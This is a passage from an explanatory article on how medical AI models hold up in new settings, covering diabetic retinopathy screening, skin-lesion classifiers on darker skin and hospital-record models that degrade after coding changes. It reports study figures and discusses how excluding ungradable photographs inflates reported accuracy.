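A small set of labelled patches is a more direct check. If a model's true accuracy at a new hospital were 78.7%, its accuracy on a random sample of 100 patches would usually fall between about 71% and 87%, which is enough to distinguish it from the 96.6% measured at the known hospitals. The patches would have to come from many slides, because patches from one slide share the same stain and often the same errors.

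## Screening for diabetic eye disease in new clinics and countries

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of preventable blindness. Early treatment can save sight, so many health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. A trained grader looks for signs such as leaking vessels and rates the retinopathy in each eye as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow. Many programmes refer patients to an eye specialist if they have moderate or worse retinopathy, or swelling at the centre of the retina (macular edema).

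Several companies sell software that does this grading, and researchers have followed Google's system from its first tests into clinics in Thailand and India. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google described a neural network trained on more than 128,000 retinal photographs. It did about as well as individual ophthalmologists or better, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026). At the more sensitive of two thresholds, it caught 97.5% of the patients who needed referral in an American test set and 96.1% in a French one. Its specificity was about 93% to 94% in both.

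### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's AI system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that tried the system.

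The system rejects photographs below a set quality standard, because a blur or a dark area may hide signs of disease. At the Thai clinics it rejected more than a fifth of photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) adds that clinics lacked rooms suited to taking good pictures. The cameras also varied, and *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues, 2022) lists seven models in Thailand's national screening programme. All seven work without the eye drops that widen the pupil. Skipping the drops is quicker for patients but lets less light into the eye.

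At first, every patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when a rejected photograph looked healthy to them, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. The system had to upload each photograph for processing, and one nurse told the researchers that a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an immediate referral could take time and money.

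*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records and referred only patients who seemed to need it. This spared some patients a journey, but specialists again had to read about a fifth of the photographs.

### Accuracy on the photographs that the system graded

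The system graded photographs accurately in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), which tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the system's accuracy, probably this one. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its grades. Specificity was about 95% for both. The study left out patients who already had a diagnosis of severe disease and those whose eyes staff could not photograph at all.

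The Aravind chain of eye hospitals in India has used the system since 2018 to screen more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites, with one photograph per patient. Three American ophthalmologists graded every photograph. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. The system graded four severe or proliferative cases as moderate, but all four patients still saw a specialist because the clinics also refer patients with moderate disease.

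The table combines these results with earlier tests that Brant and colleagues list. One of those tests, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used stored photographs from Thailand's national programme. The programme's own graders had a sensitivity of only 74% on these photographs.

| Google's system | Cases to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
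|---|---|---|---|
| US test set, 2016 | Moderate or worse retinopathy, or macular edema | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| French test set, 2016 | Moderate or worse retinopathy, or macular edema | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Thailand, stored photographs, 2019 | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| India, two groups of patients and two versions of the model, 2019 | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 88.9% to 93.0% | 92.2% to 97.8% |
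| Thailand, in clinics, 2022 | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, routine use, 2025 | Sight-threatening disease | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The studies define a case differently, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the system's performance clearly did not collapse in either country. India was less of a new setting than Thailand, because some of the system's training photographs came from three Indian hospitals. Google helped to fund the Thai trial and employs several of the Indian study's authors. None of these studies measured whether screening saved anyone's sight, and according to the Croatian review, neither does most research on such software.

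### How leaving out rejected photographs raises the score

The Indian accuracy figures cover only photographs that were good enough to grade. The system rejected 947 of the 4,537 photographs (20.9%), about the same share as in the Thai clinics. The ophthalmologists found only 596 unreadable (13.1%), so they could read at least 351 of the photographs that the system rejected.

Suppose 1,000 people attend screening and 100 of them need a referral. The software rejects a fifth of the photographs, both from people who need a referral and from those who don't, and grades 95% of the rest correctly.

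| | Need a referral | Do not need one |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph rejected | 20 | 180 |
| Graded correctly | 76 | 684 |
| Graded wrongly | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

A study that leaves out the rejected photographs would report a sensitivity of 76/80 and a specificity of 684/720, both 95%, even though only 76% of people with the disease and 76% of people without it received a correct grade.

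The effect on patients depends on what the clinic does about rejected photographs. If it refers everyone with a rejected photograph, it finds 96 of the 100 cases, but specificity falls to 76% (684/900). Specialists then see 312 people, of whom 31% need a specialist. Based on the published figures, they would have expected 140 people, of whom 68% needed one. If nobody follows up the rejected photographs, or the patients do not make the journey, the programme misses 24 cases instead of four and its sensitivity is 76%.

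The same recalculation works for the Indian results. Four missed cases and a sensitivity of 97.0% imply 133 severe or proliferative cases, but the ophthalmologists found 146. The system had presumably rejected the photographs of the other 13, so it recognised 129 of the 146 cases as severe, or 88%. The clinics also refer people whose photographs are rejected, and all 146 patients got a referral.

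This policy creates extra work for specialists and unnecessary trips for patients with healthy eyes. The system rejected more photographs (947) than it graded as showing moderate or worse retinopathy (674). Staff could use eye drops and try again if every photograph of an eye failed, so there may have been fewer unnecessary trips than the number of rejections suggests. The rejection rate was higher among patients over 60 (32.5%) than among the rest (14.9%), possibly because cataracts and small pupils are more common in old age.

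Brant and colleagues explain that Google, the developer, set the strictness of the quality check to protect the accuracy of the grades, and that each institution could in principle change it. A looser check would reject fewer photographs but would probably lead to more wrong grades. When a system moves from good photographs to poor ones, its performance can therefore fall without any change in its published accuracy, because it rejects more photographs instead of grading more of them wrongly.

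Counting every ungradable result as a correct referral can be misleading too. *The Path to Validating AI Screening Systems* (Retina Today, 2022) describes an earlier study of three systems on 20,258 patients, in which one system labelled every patient as either diseased or ungradable. Its sensitivity was 100%, but it cleared none of the healthy patients.

### Seven commercial systems on American veterans

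*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's 2016 test among many that processed or removed poor photographs. *Replication study* (2018), which tried to reproduce Google's test, cites an estimate that a quarter of the photographs in a public release from one of Google's American sources are too poor to grade. Lee and colleagues gave the software every photograph, whatever its quality, using 311,604 images of 23,724 veterans screened in Seattle or Atlanta between 2006 and 2018.

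Five companies supplied seven systems, all of which had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the original grades from the veterans' health service. These figures are much lower than Google's, but the task was harder because the veterans' service refers patients with even mild retinopathy, which can mean a single tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

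The study also counted an unreadable photograph as a reason for referral, so a system lost sensitivity whenever it passed one as healthy. Graders found retinopathy at similar rates in the two cities, 13.7% of visits in Seattle and 12.3% in Atlanta. But the photographs from another 16.2% of Seattle visits were unreadable, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff gave every patient eye drops and retook poor pictures. Across both cities, almost half of the visits that the software should have flagged had unreadable photographs. A system with a sensitivity of 51% may therefore have made many of its errors on unreadable photographs, and did not necessarily miss half of the patients with retinopathy.

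A smaller test gives clearer evidence of the systems' errors, because specialists regraded the photographs from 735 visits without seeing the original grades. Only one of the seven systems matched the health service's graders on both sensitivity and specificity. Two others caught more cases (93%, against 82% for the graders) but raised more false alarms.

The graders missed none of the readable photographs that showed at least moderate retinopathy. Three systems did about as well, and three did significantly worse. The worst system missed 11 of 43 cases (25.6%) of proliferative disease, the most dangerous kind. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 40%. Even 15% would be dangerous in a screening programme, since Brant and colleagues report that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years.

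Approval or clinical use therefore did not guarantee that a product would match a hospital's own graders. Lee and colleagues agreed to hide which company made which system, so a hospital could not use the results to choose one. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved one of the seven. It must have been Eyenuk's EyeArt, because the maker of the only other approved system did not take part. The published results do not show how EyeArt did. Of the 23 companies invited, 18 did not complete the study, and their products may be better or worse than those tested.

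### Eight systems in London

In a newer study, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues compared eight systems, identified by name, on about 1.2 million photographs from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. None of the developers had used these photographs for training. The companies had volunteered, as in the American study. Google's system was among the 25 invited but did not take part.

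All eight systems were good at finding serious disease. Their sensitivity for proliferative retinopathy was between 95.8% and 99.5%, so the weakest missed about one case in 24. The colour of the retina varies with ethnicity and can affect the quality of a photograph, but sensitivity for serious disease usually varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. Three companies, including Eyenuk, took part in both comparisons. The London programme gives every patient eye drops, and some of the software was probably newer, but neither study can show how much each difference contributed to the better results.

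Results were more mixed for all patients who needed a referral, most of whom had mild retinopathy with signs of disease near the centre of the retina.

| System | Sensitivity, readable photographs | Sensitivity, with unreadable photographs counted as referrals | Flagged among patients who did not need a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.8% |
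| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 24.6% |

England requires its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 80%. On readable photographs, only Remidio met both standards. Rudnicka and colleagues propose using the software only to decide which photographs a person should look at, so a false alarm would take up a grader's time but not send a patient to hospital. Used this way, the systems could cut the number of visits needing a human grader by 26% to 77%.

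The second column of figures shows an error that neither sensitivity on good photographs nor a rejection rate would detect. The safe response to an unreadable photograph is to flag it, but MONA often cleared such photographs, so its sensitivity fell by nine points when the researchers included them. Among patients aged 75 and over it fell from 76.2% to 59.1%, so MONA cleared more than 40% of the patients in this group whose photographs the human graders could not read. Some of those patients may have had healthy eyes, but their photographs could not show it.

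Human graders also had more trouble with older patients. London's first-line graders recognised that 99.4% of active proliferative cases in patients under 30 needed referral, but only 91.7% in patients aged 75 and over. Some of the software's losses in this older group are therefore due to harder photographs rather than a difference from its training data.

### Handheld cameras in Indian homes

Changing the camera and the person using it can cause wrong grades and failures of the quality check. The Singapore Eye Research Institute developed a system, now sold by Zeiss, on photographs of eyes whose pupils had been widened with drops. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tests it on photographs that field workers took with handheld cameras and without drops, in a house-to-house survey across 20 regions of India.

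The survey covered 20,489 eyes. The system identified only 63% of those that needed a referral, and only 30% of the eyes it marked for referral needed one. Its quality check rejected about 9% of the readable eyes and accepted about 35% of the unreadable ones.

*Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model trained on photographs of this kind, probably from the same survey. The model had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0%, slightly better than the agreement between human graders. Handheld photographs can therefore be graded accurately, which suggests that much of the Zeiss system's loss came from the change in cameras and conditions. However, the comparison favours the local model because it was validated only internally.

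## Skin-lesion classifiers on darker skin

In most of the cases above, a model moved to a new hospital or clinic, and the cameras, staff and labels changed along with the patients. Researchers can compare how skin-cancer classifiers perform on different groups of patients within one hospital system. These networks take a picture of a mark or growth on the skin and score how likely it is to be cancer. Most of their training pictures show light skin.

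Researchers usually describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). It was designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, so it is only a rough measure of colour. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) mentions one system for which less than 3% of the validation cases were type V and only one case was type VI.

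### 656 biopsied lesions from Stanford

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), the first public collection of skin photographs with both varied skin tones and diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. Stanford's clinics photograph every lesion they biopsy, usually with a smartphone, and the researchers searched ten years of records for Black, Hispanic and Latino patients.

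For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), the researchers looked for one with the same diagnosis on light skin (types I and II), in a patient of the same sex and similar age. If they found none, they accepted a similar diagnosis and kept the ratio of cancers to harmless lesions the same. The final set had 208 images of light skin (49 cancers) and 207 of dark skin (48 cancers). It also included 241 images of medium skin (74 cancers), which were not matched to the other groups.

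The team tested three classifiers. ModelDerm was an existing online system trained mostly on ordinary photographs of white and Asian patients. The team trained the other two, DeepDerm and HAM 10000, on images of mainly white patients. DeepDerm was developed in the same way as a well-known 2017 network and trained on several image collections, including Stanford's own. HAM 10000, named after its training collection, was trained only on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument held against the skin.

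A fall on dark skin can combine a general loss, which affects every group when a model meets new data, with a gap between groups on the same data. The AUROCs allow a simple split:

original − dark = (original − light) + (light − dark)

| | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM 10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test data | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| All of DDI | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Light skin | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
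| Dark skin | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| General loss (original − light) | 0.29 to 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gap (light − dark) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

For all three models, the general loss in performance was larger than the gap between light and dark skin. But that loss left the models with so little ability on light skin that the gap removed most of what remained. ModelDerm scored 0.14 above guessing on light skin and 0.05 above it on dark skin, and DeepDerm was no better than guessing on dark skin.

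With the thresholds from the original test data, ModelDerm caught 20 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of the 48 on dark skin, while DeepDerm caught 34 and 11. DeepDerm also wrongly flagged 62% of harmless lesions on light skin and 32% on dark skin, so it seems to have given lower scores to both cancers and harmless lesions on dark skin. Part of the loss in sensitivity therefore came from the threshold, as with the chest X-rays. HAM 10000's threshold failed on all skin tones, with sensitivity falling from 68% on its own test data to 6%.

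### Whether the set was too small or too hard

The sample is large enough to show that the models did worse overall, since even the upper ends of the margins of error for the whole set (0.61 to 0.71) are far below the original scores. The evidence for a gap between skin tones is weaker, because each group has fewer than 50 cancers. Judging by the published margins, chance could plausibly explain the gaps for ModelDerm and DeepDerm, but probably not the one for HAM 10000. The three results are also not independent, because all three models classified the same images.

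Small samples are still a problem for studies that use DDI. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) divides DDI into five parts for testing, each with about 41 images of dark skin. In 2024 Stanford University researchers released a second set, DDI-2, with 665 photographs of 550 Asian patients, a group missing from DDI.

DDI is also harder than an ordinary test set. Doctors do not biopsy moles that look plainly harmless, so its benign lesions had all raised some concern. Three dermatologists who judged the photographs without examining the patients had a combined AUROC of only 0.72. On light skin they scored 0.75, slightly above the HAM 10000 model's 0.72, which suggests that much of that model's general loss came from harder cases.

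The dermatologists also did worse on dark skin, with an AUROC of 0.62. Their gap of 0.13 is about as large as the models' gaps, so the dark-skin cases may have been harder for anyone to judge from a photograph. But the dermatologists may also have done worse because they had less training on dark skin, which textbooks seldom show.

### What fine-tuning recovered

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on 60% of the DDI images, used another 20% to choose the best version, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with 20 random splits and averaged the results. They could not fine-tune ModelDerm, because they had only online access to it.

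| AUROC before and after fine-tuning | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.77 |

The gap between light and dark skin disappeared, and both models scored well above the dermatologists on dark skin. The original HAM 10000 model had scored only 0.02 lower than a version adapted to the new images on light skin, but 0.20 lower on dark skin. This suggests that its general loss came mostly from the difficulty of the images, and the gap from its training data. However, a few hundred images may be too few for adaptation to recover all the lost performance.

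The test images came from the same clinics as the fine-tuning images, so the experiment does not show that the adapted models would perform equally well on light and dark skin at another hospital.

### Training images, labels and diseases

The most obvious explanation for the gap is that the training data had too few images of dark skin. Three training methods meant to make a model work equally well across groups did not help DeepDerm, whose AUROC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. Daneshjou and colleagues take this as a sign that the data were at fault. But *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, explains that the training images had no skin-type labels, so the methods had to balance the sources of the images instead.

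Equal numbers of training images may not make models work equally well on lighter and darker skin. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained a separate model for each skin group to tell melanoma from basal cell carcinoma. Each model had 150 images, and the one for lighter skin still did better, according to *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2025 review. With so few images, differences in image quality could explain the result.

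Label errors could also create a gap. Many training labels come from dermatologists looking at photographs, and the three dermatologists in the DDI study recognised 84% of cancers on light skin but only 40% on dark skin. A model trained on such labels would learn to classify many cancers on dark skin as harmless. Label errors cannot be the main cause of the HAM 10000 model's gap, which was the largest, because biopsies had confirmed every cancer in its training data.

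Despite the matching, the mix of diseases differed between light and dark skin. Common diagnoses made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The rest were rare cancers, such as lymphomas of the skin, which seldom or never appeared in the models' training data. When the researchers left out all rare diseases, the gap disappeared for ModelDerm (0.68 on light skin, 0.70 on dark) and for the dermatologists (0.80 and 0.81). It remained for DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and HAM 10000 (0.75 and 0.62), but with only 16 cancers on dark skin, none of these comparisons is precise.

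Even on common diseases, the dermatologists caught 93% of cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin. They ranked lesions by how likely they were to be cancerous equally well in both groups, but were less inclined to call a lesion malignant on dark skin.

Later work also suggests that differences in disease mix affect accuracy. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model that chooses among 419 skin conditions. The model's top three diagnoses included the correct one for 83% of cases in an internal test, but for 74% of Stanford cases with photographs taken by clinicians and 71% of those with photographs taken by patients. Resampling the Stanford cases to match the diseases in the development data raised the two Stanford figures to 84% and 79%. Errors were associated with the type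 of condition but not with skin type. However, only 63 of the 1,480 patients with a recorded skin type had type V or VI, too few to rule out a gap in accuracy.

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of disease. A network trained on skin cancers had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 when sorting familiar tumours, but 0.21 when sorting mostly non-cancerous conditions, such as rashes and infections, into seven categories. The accuracy of DermLIP, a foundation model trained on many kinds of skin disease, fell only from 0.52 to 0.36.

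A gap caused by disease mix still matters to patients. If the cancers that doctors find on dark skin are more often rare types, a model trained only on common cancers will miss more cancers on dark skin than on light skin. Adding training images of common cancers on dark skin would do little to help.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Results from recent evaluations are inconsistent. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined six studies and found an AUROC of 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. The 0.07 gap is smaller than those in the DDI study, but it is between broader groups, so it is not clear evidence of improvement.

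Kunwor and colleagues tested foundation models on DDI, using the dermatology models DermLIP and MONET, and DINOv3, which learned from everyday images. Balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between each model's best and worst skin-tone groups. The test data had only about 15 to 20 cancers per group, so sampling error alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.1. DINOv3 did worst on the darkest skin, but the network trained on skin cancers did worst on the lightest.

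*DermINO* (2025) reports stable accuracy across all six skin types for the foundation model it introduces. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports each model's accuracy in its worst-performing group. For two rival models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, that group was type VI skin, the darkest, with accuracies of 28% and 10%. Both studies used Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of images from online atlases. Its diagnoses were not confirmed by biopsy, so label errors may have affected the results.

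General-purpose chatbots still show a large gap between skin tones on DDI. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the three most likely diagnoses for each image and scored each answer by how high the correct diagnosis ranked. Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their scores.

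Differences in disease mix could explain most of this gap. Suppose the models scored zero on every rare cancer and did equally well on common cancers at every skin tone. Gemini's average of 2.10 on light skin would then imply an average of 2.10 × 49/42 = 2.45 on common cancers. Multiplying this by the share of common cancers in each other group gives the predictions below.

| Average score on cancers | Common cancers | Gemini, predicted | Gemini, actual | ChatGPT, predicted | ChatGPT, actual |
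|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 42 of 49 | – | 2.10 | – | 1.37 |
| Medium skin | 65 of 74 | 2.15 | 2.09 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Dark skin | 16 of 48 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Predictions that assume skin colour has no effect are close to the actual scores. However, the assumption about rare cancers is extreme, and the more of these cancers the models recognised, the less of the gap disease mix can explain. Separate scores for common and rare cancers would show how much it explains, but Bhagwat and colleagues do not report them.

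GPT-5.2 did no worse on dark skin in another set of biopsied lesions. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) tested it on dermoscopic images of 460 lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups. The model correctly judged whether a lesion was malignant in 63% of cases on the darkest skin and 55% on the lightest. Its overall accuracy was 56%, when guessing would give about 50%, so it had little accuracy to lose on darker skin. The 2025 review describes a test of 324 biopsy-confirmed images in which an older model, ChatGPT-4o, was significantly less accurate at recognising melanoma on darker skin.

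The general loss also persists in some newer models. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 included the correct diagnosis in its top three for 32% to 49% of cases in three public collections, but for only 25% of real hospital consultations from the images alone. Adding the referring doctor's notes raised the hospital figure to 39%. The hospital cases were probably harder, since 44% were severe, compared with about 19% in the public collections.

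In a real-world test reported in The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, the dermatology foundation model PanDerm separated cancers from harmless lesions with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the combined judgement of the human readers. Expert dermatologists still caught more of the cancers than PanDerm did.

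## Hospital-record models and Google Flu Trends as years pass

A model can get worse over time even in the hospital where it was trained. Staff may start storing measurements under new names or codes, so the model no longer receives usable inputs. Patients and their care may change, so the same measurements come to indicate a different risk. A model's alerts can also change the outcomes researchers use to evaluate it. If an alert leads a doctor to prevent an illness, it will look like a false alarm in the records.

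Researchers seldom test for these effects. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) found that none of the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health took time into account in its evaluation. One reason is that public collections of patient records usually hide the dates to protect privacy. MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, shifts each patient's dates by a random amount and gives the true period only as a three-year range (*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, 2026). Most developers therefore mix all the years and test on a random sample, so the model has already been trained on data from the same years it is tested on.

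### A new record system in 2008

For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained permission to use the real years of the records in MIMIC-III, an older version of the collection, covering 2001 to 2012. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die in the unit and whether the stay would last more than three days. The researchers tested the models on each year from 2003 onwards, each time training them on all earlier years.

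In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and the new system stored every measurement under a new number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained on the old records had a weight for item 211, which was now always empty, and no useful weight for item 220045. Most of the model's inputs had therefore disappeared, even though the patients were much the same.

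The researchers also built a version of the data that did not depend on the item numbers. They sorted the 181 raw measurements by hand into 68 clinical concepts, then converted the measurements in each concept to the same units and averaged them. For example, one concept combined both heart-rate items, and another combined three ways of measuring blood glucose. The table shows the results for predicting death. Each fall listed is the largest drop from the first test year to any later year.

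| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, concepts | Largest fall, raw items | Largest fall, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a recurrent neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a recurrent network designed for missing data) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

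For length of stay, grouping reduced the random forest's largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03. Automatic methods were less reliable. Software that matched items by their written descriptions helped the logistic regression and the GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models.

Even when retrained each year on all earlier years of data, most models using raw items were slow to recover. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of records from the new system. Old records still made up most of the training data at that point, which may explain the slow recovery.

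Testing on mixed years would have hidden much of this loss. The random forest that used raw items had an AUROC of 0.82 when the researchers ignored dates, but averaged 0.76 when they tested it on each new year. With clinical concepts instead of raw items, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

Useful inputs can also disappear permanently. Zhou and colleagues predicted five-year survival using data from US cancer registries. In 1988 the registries added a new set of fields for how far a tumour had spread, and models of lung-cancer survival trained after that ranked patients much better. The registries dropped those fields in 2003, and the AUROC of models that depended on them fell sharply. Models also trained on patients from before 1988 avoided this fall, probably because they had learned to predict survival without the fields.

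### Whether new diagnosis codes explain the fall in Wild-Time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of changes over time, reports another large loss, this time in MIMIC-IV. One of its tasks is to use the codes for a patient's diagnoses and treatments to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. A network trained on admissions from 2008 to 2013 had an AUROC of 0.909 on held-out patients from those years and 0.729 on patients from 2014 to 2019. The task tests how a model's performance changes over time, but doctors could not use such a model at the bedside because hospitals assign these codes at the end of a stay.

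In October 2015, US hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The code for obesity, for example, changed from 27800 to E66. *Benchmarking with MIMIC-IV, an irregular, spare clinical time series dataset* (2024) counts 209,359 admissions with ICD-9 codes and 122,317 with ICD-10 codes. Yao and colleagues describe all their inputs as ICD-9 codes and mention no conversion in their account of the dataset, so it is unclear what the network received for admissions after the switch.

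The timing of the drop fits a change of codes. The AUROC was 0.658 in the worse of the two test periods, which implies about 0.80 in the other. Yao and colleagues report that performance on this task declined with time, so the 0.80 should be from 2014–2016, when the old codes were in use for 21 of the 36 months, and the 0.658 from 2017–2019, when only the new codes were in use. But a gradual change in patients could produce the same pattern.

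In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the codes directly, though on a different task. They used MIMIC-IV to build models that predict sepsis in intensive care from inputs like those of version 1 of Epic's model, which is not public. They trained the models on patients from 2008–2010, with and without nine inputs based on ICD codes.

| AUROC for sepsis | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
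|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, with ICD codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Recurrent network, without | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, with ICD codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, without | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The recurrent network lost 0.204 with the codes and 0.045 without them, so the codes account for more than three-quarters of its fall. The loss appeared in the period when the hospital switched, and before then the codes had added almost nothing to the network's performance. But the logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the codes.

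Part of the network's loss may be due to how the researchers defined the inputs. For five of the nine illnesses, including diabetes and high blood pressure, their list contains only ICD-10 codes. Those inputs would have been empty throughout the training years and started to fill in late 2015, when the network had no basis for weighting them. Translating all the codes between ICD-9 and ICD-10 might have prevented much of the loss.

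Other results suggest that deaths at this hospital did not become much harder to predict. Yang and colleagues also predicted death in intensive care from vital signs and basic facts such as age. Their recurrent network's AUROC rose from 0.745 in 2008–2010 to 0.777 in 2017–2019, and their logistic regression's stayed at about 0.69. Zhou and colleagues found a roughly stable AUROC for the same outcome. Both studies covered only intensive-care patients, while Wild-Time includes other admissions.

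The switch to ICD-10 is therefore the most likely main cause of the fall in Wild-Time, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would translate both sets of codes into one list of diseases and retrain the network. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the AUROC on later patients had a standard deviation of 0.09 across three training runs. The fall also depended on the training method, and one method designed to find patterns that hold in every period reached an AUROC of 0.780. The benchmark provides little evidence of how often performance falls this much over time, because Yao and colleagues chose only datasets on which it fell substantially.

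### Gradual changes in patients and care

The recurrent network that Yang and colleagues trained became much worse at predicting stays of three days or more, with its AUROC falling from 0.661 to 0.564, even though the same inputs predicted death equally well in every period. A likely reason is that length of stay depends partly on hospitals' discharge practices, which can change, while death depends less on hospital policies.

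Changes in care can also alter a recorded outcome when its definition depends on what staff do. The Sepsis-3 definition, for example, depends on when staff order cultures and antibiotics. Over the decade, staff at the Boston hospital took fewer samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded start of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission, though the disease itself may not have started any later. People familiar with the hospital told the researchers that it had acquired or joined with several others, which may have changed its patients and routines.

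Slow changes often affect calibration before they affect ranking. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven kinds of model to predict which patients would develop kidney injury in hospital. They trained the models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed close to 0.75, but according to Van Calster and colleagues, every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

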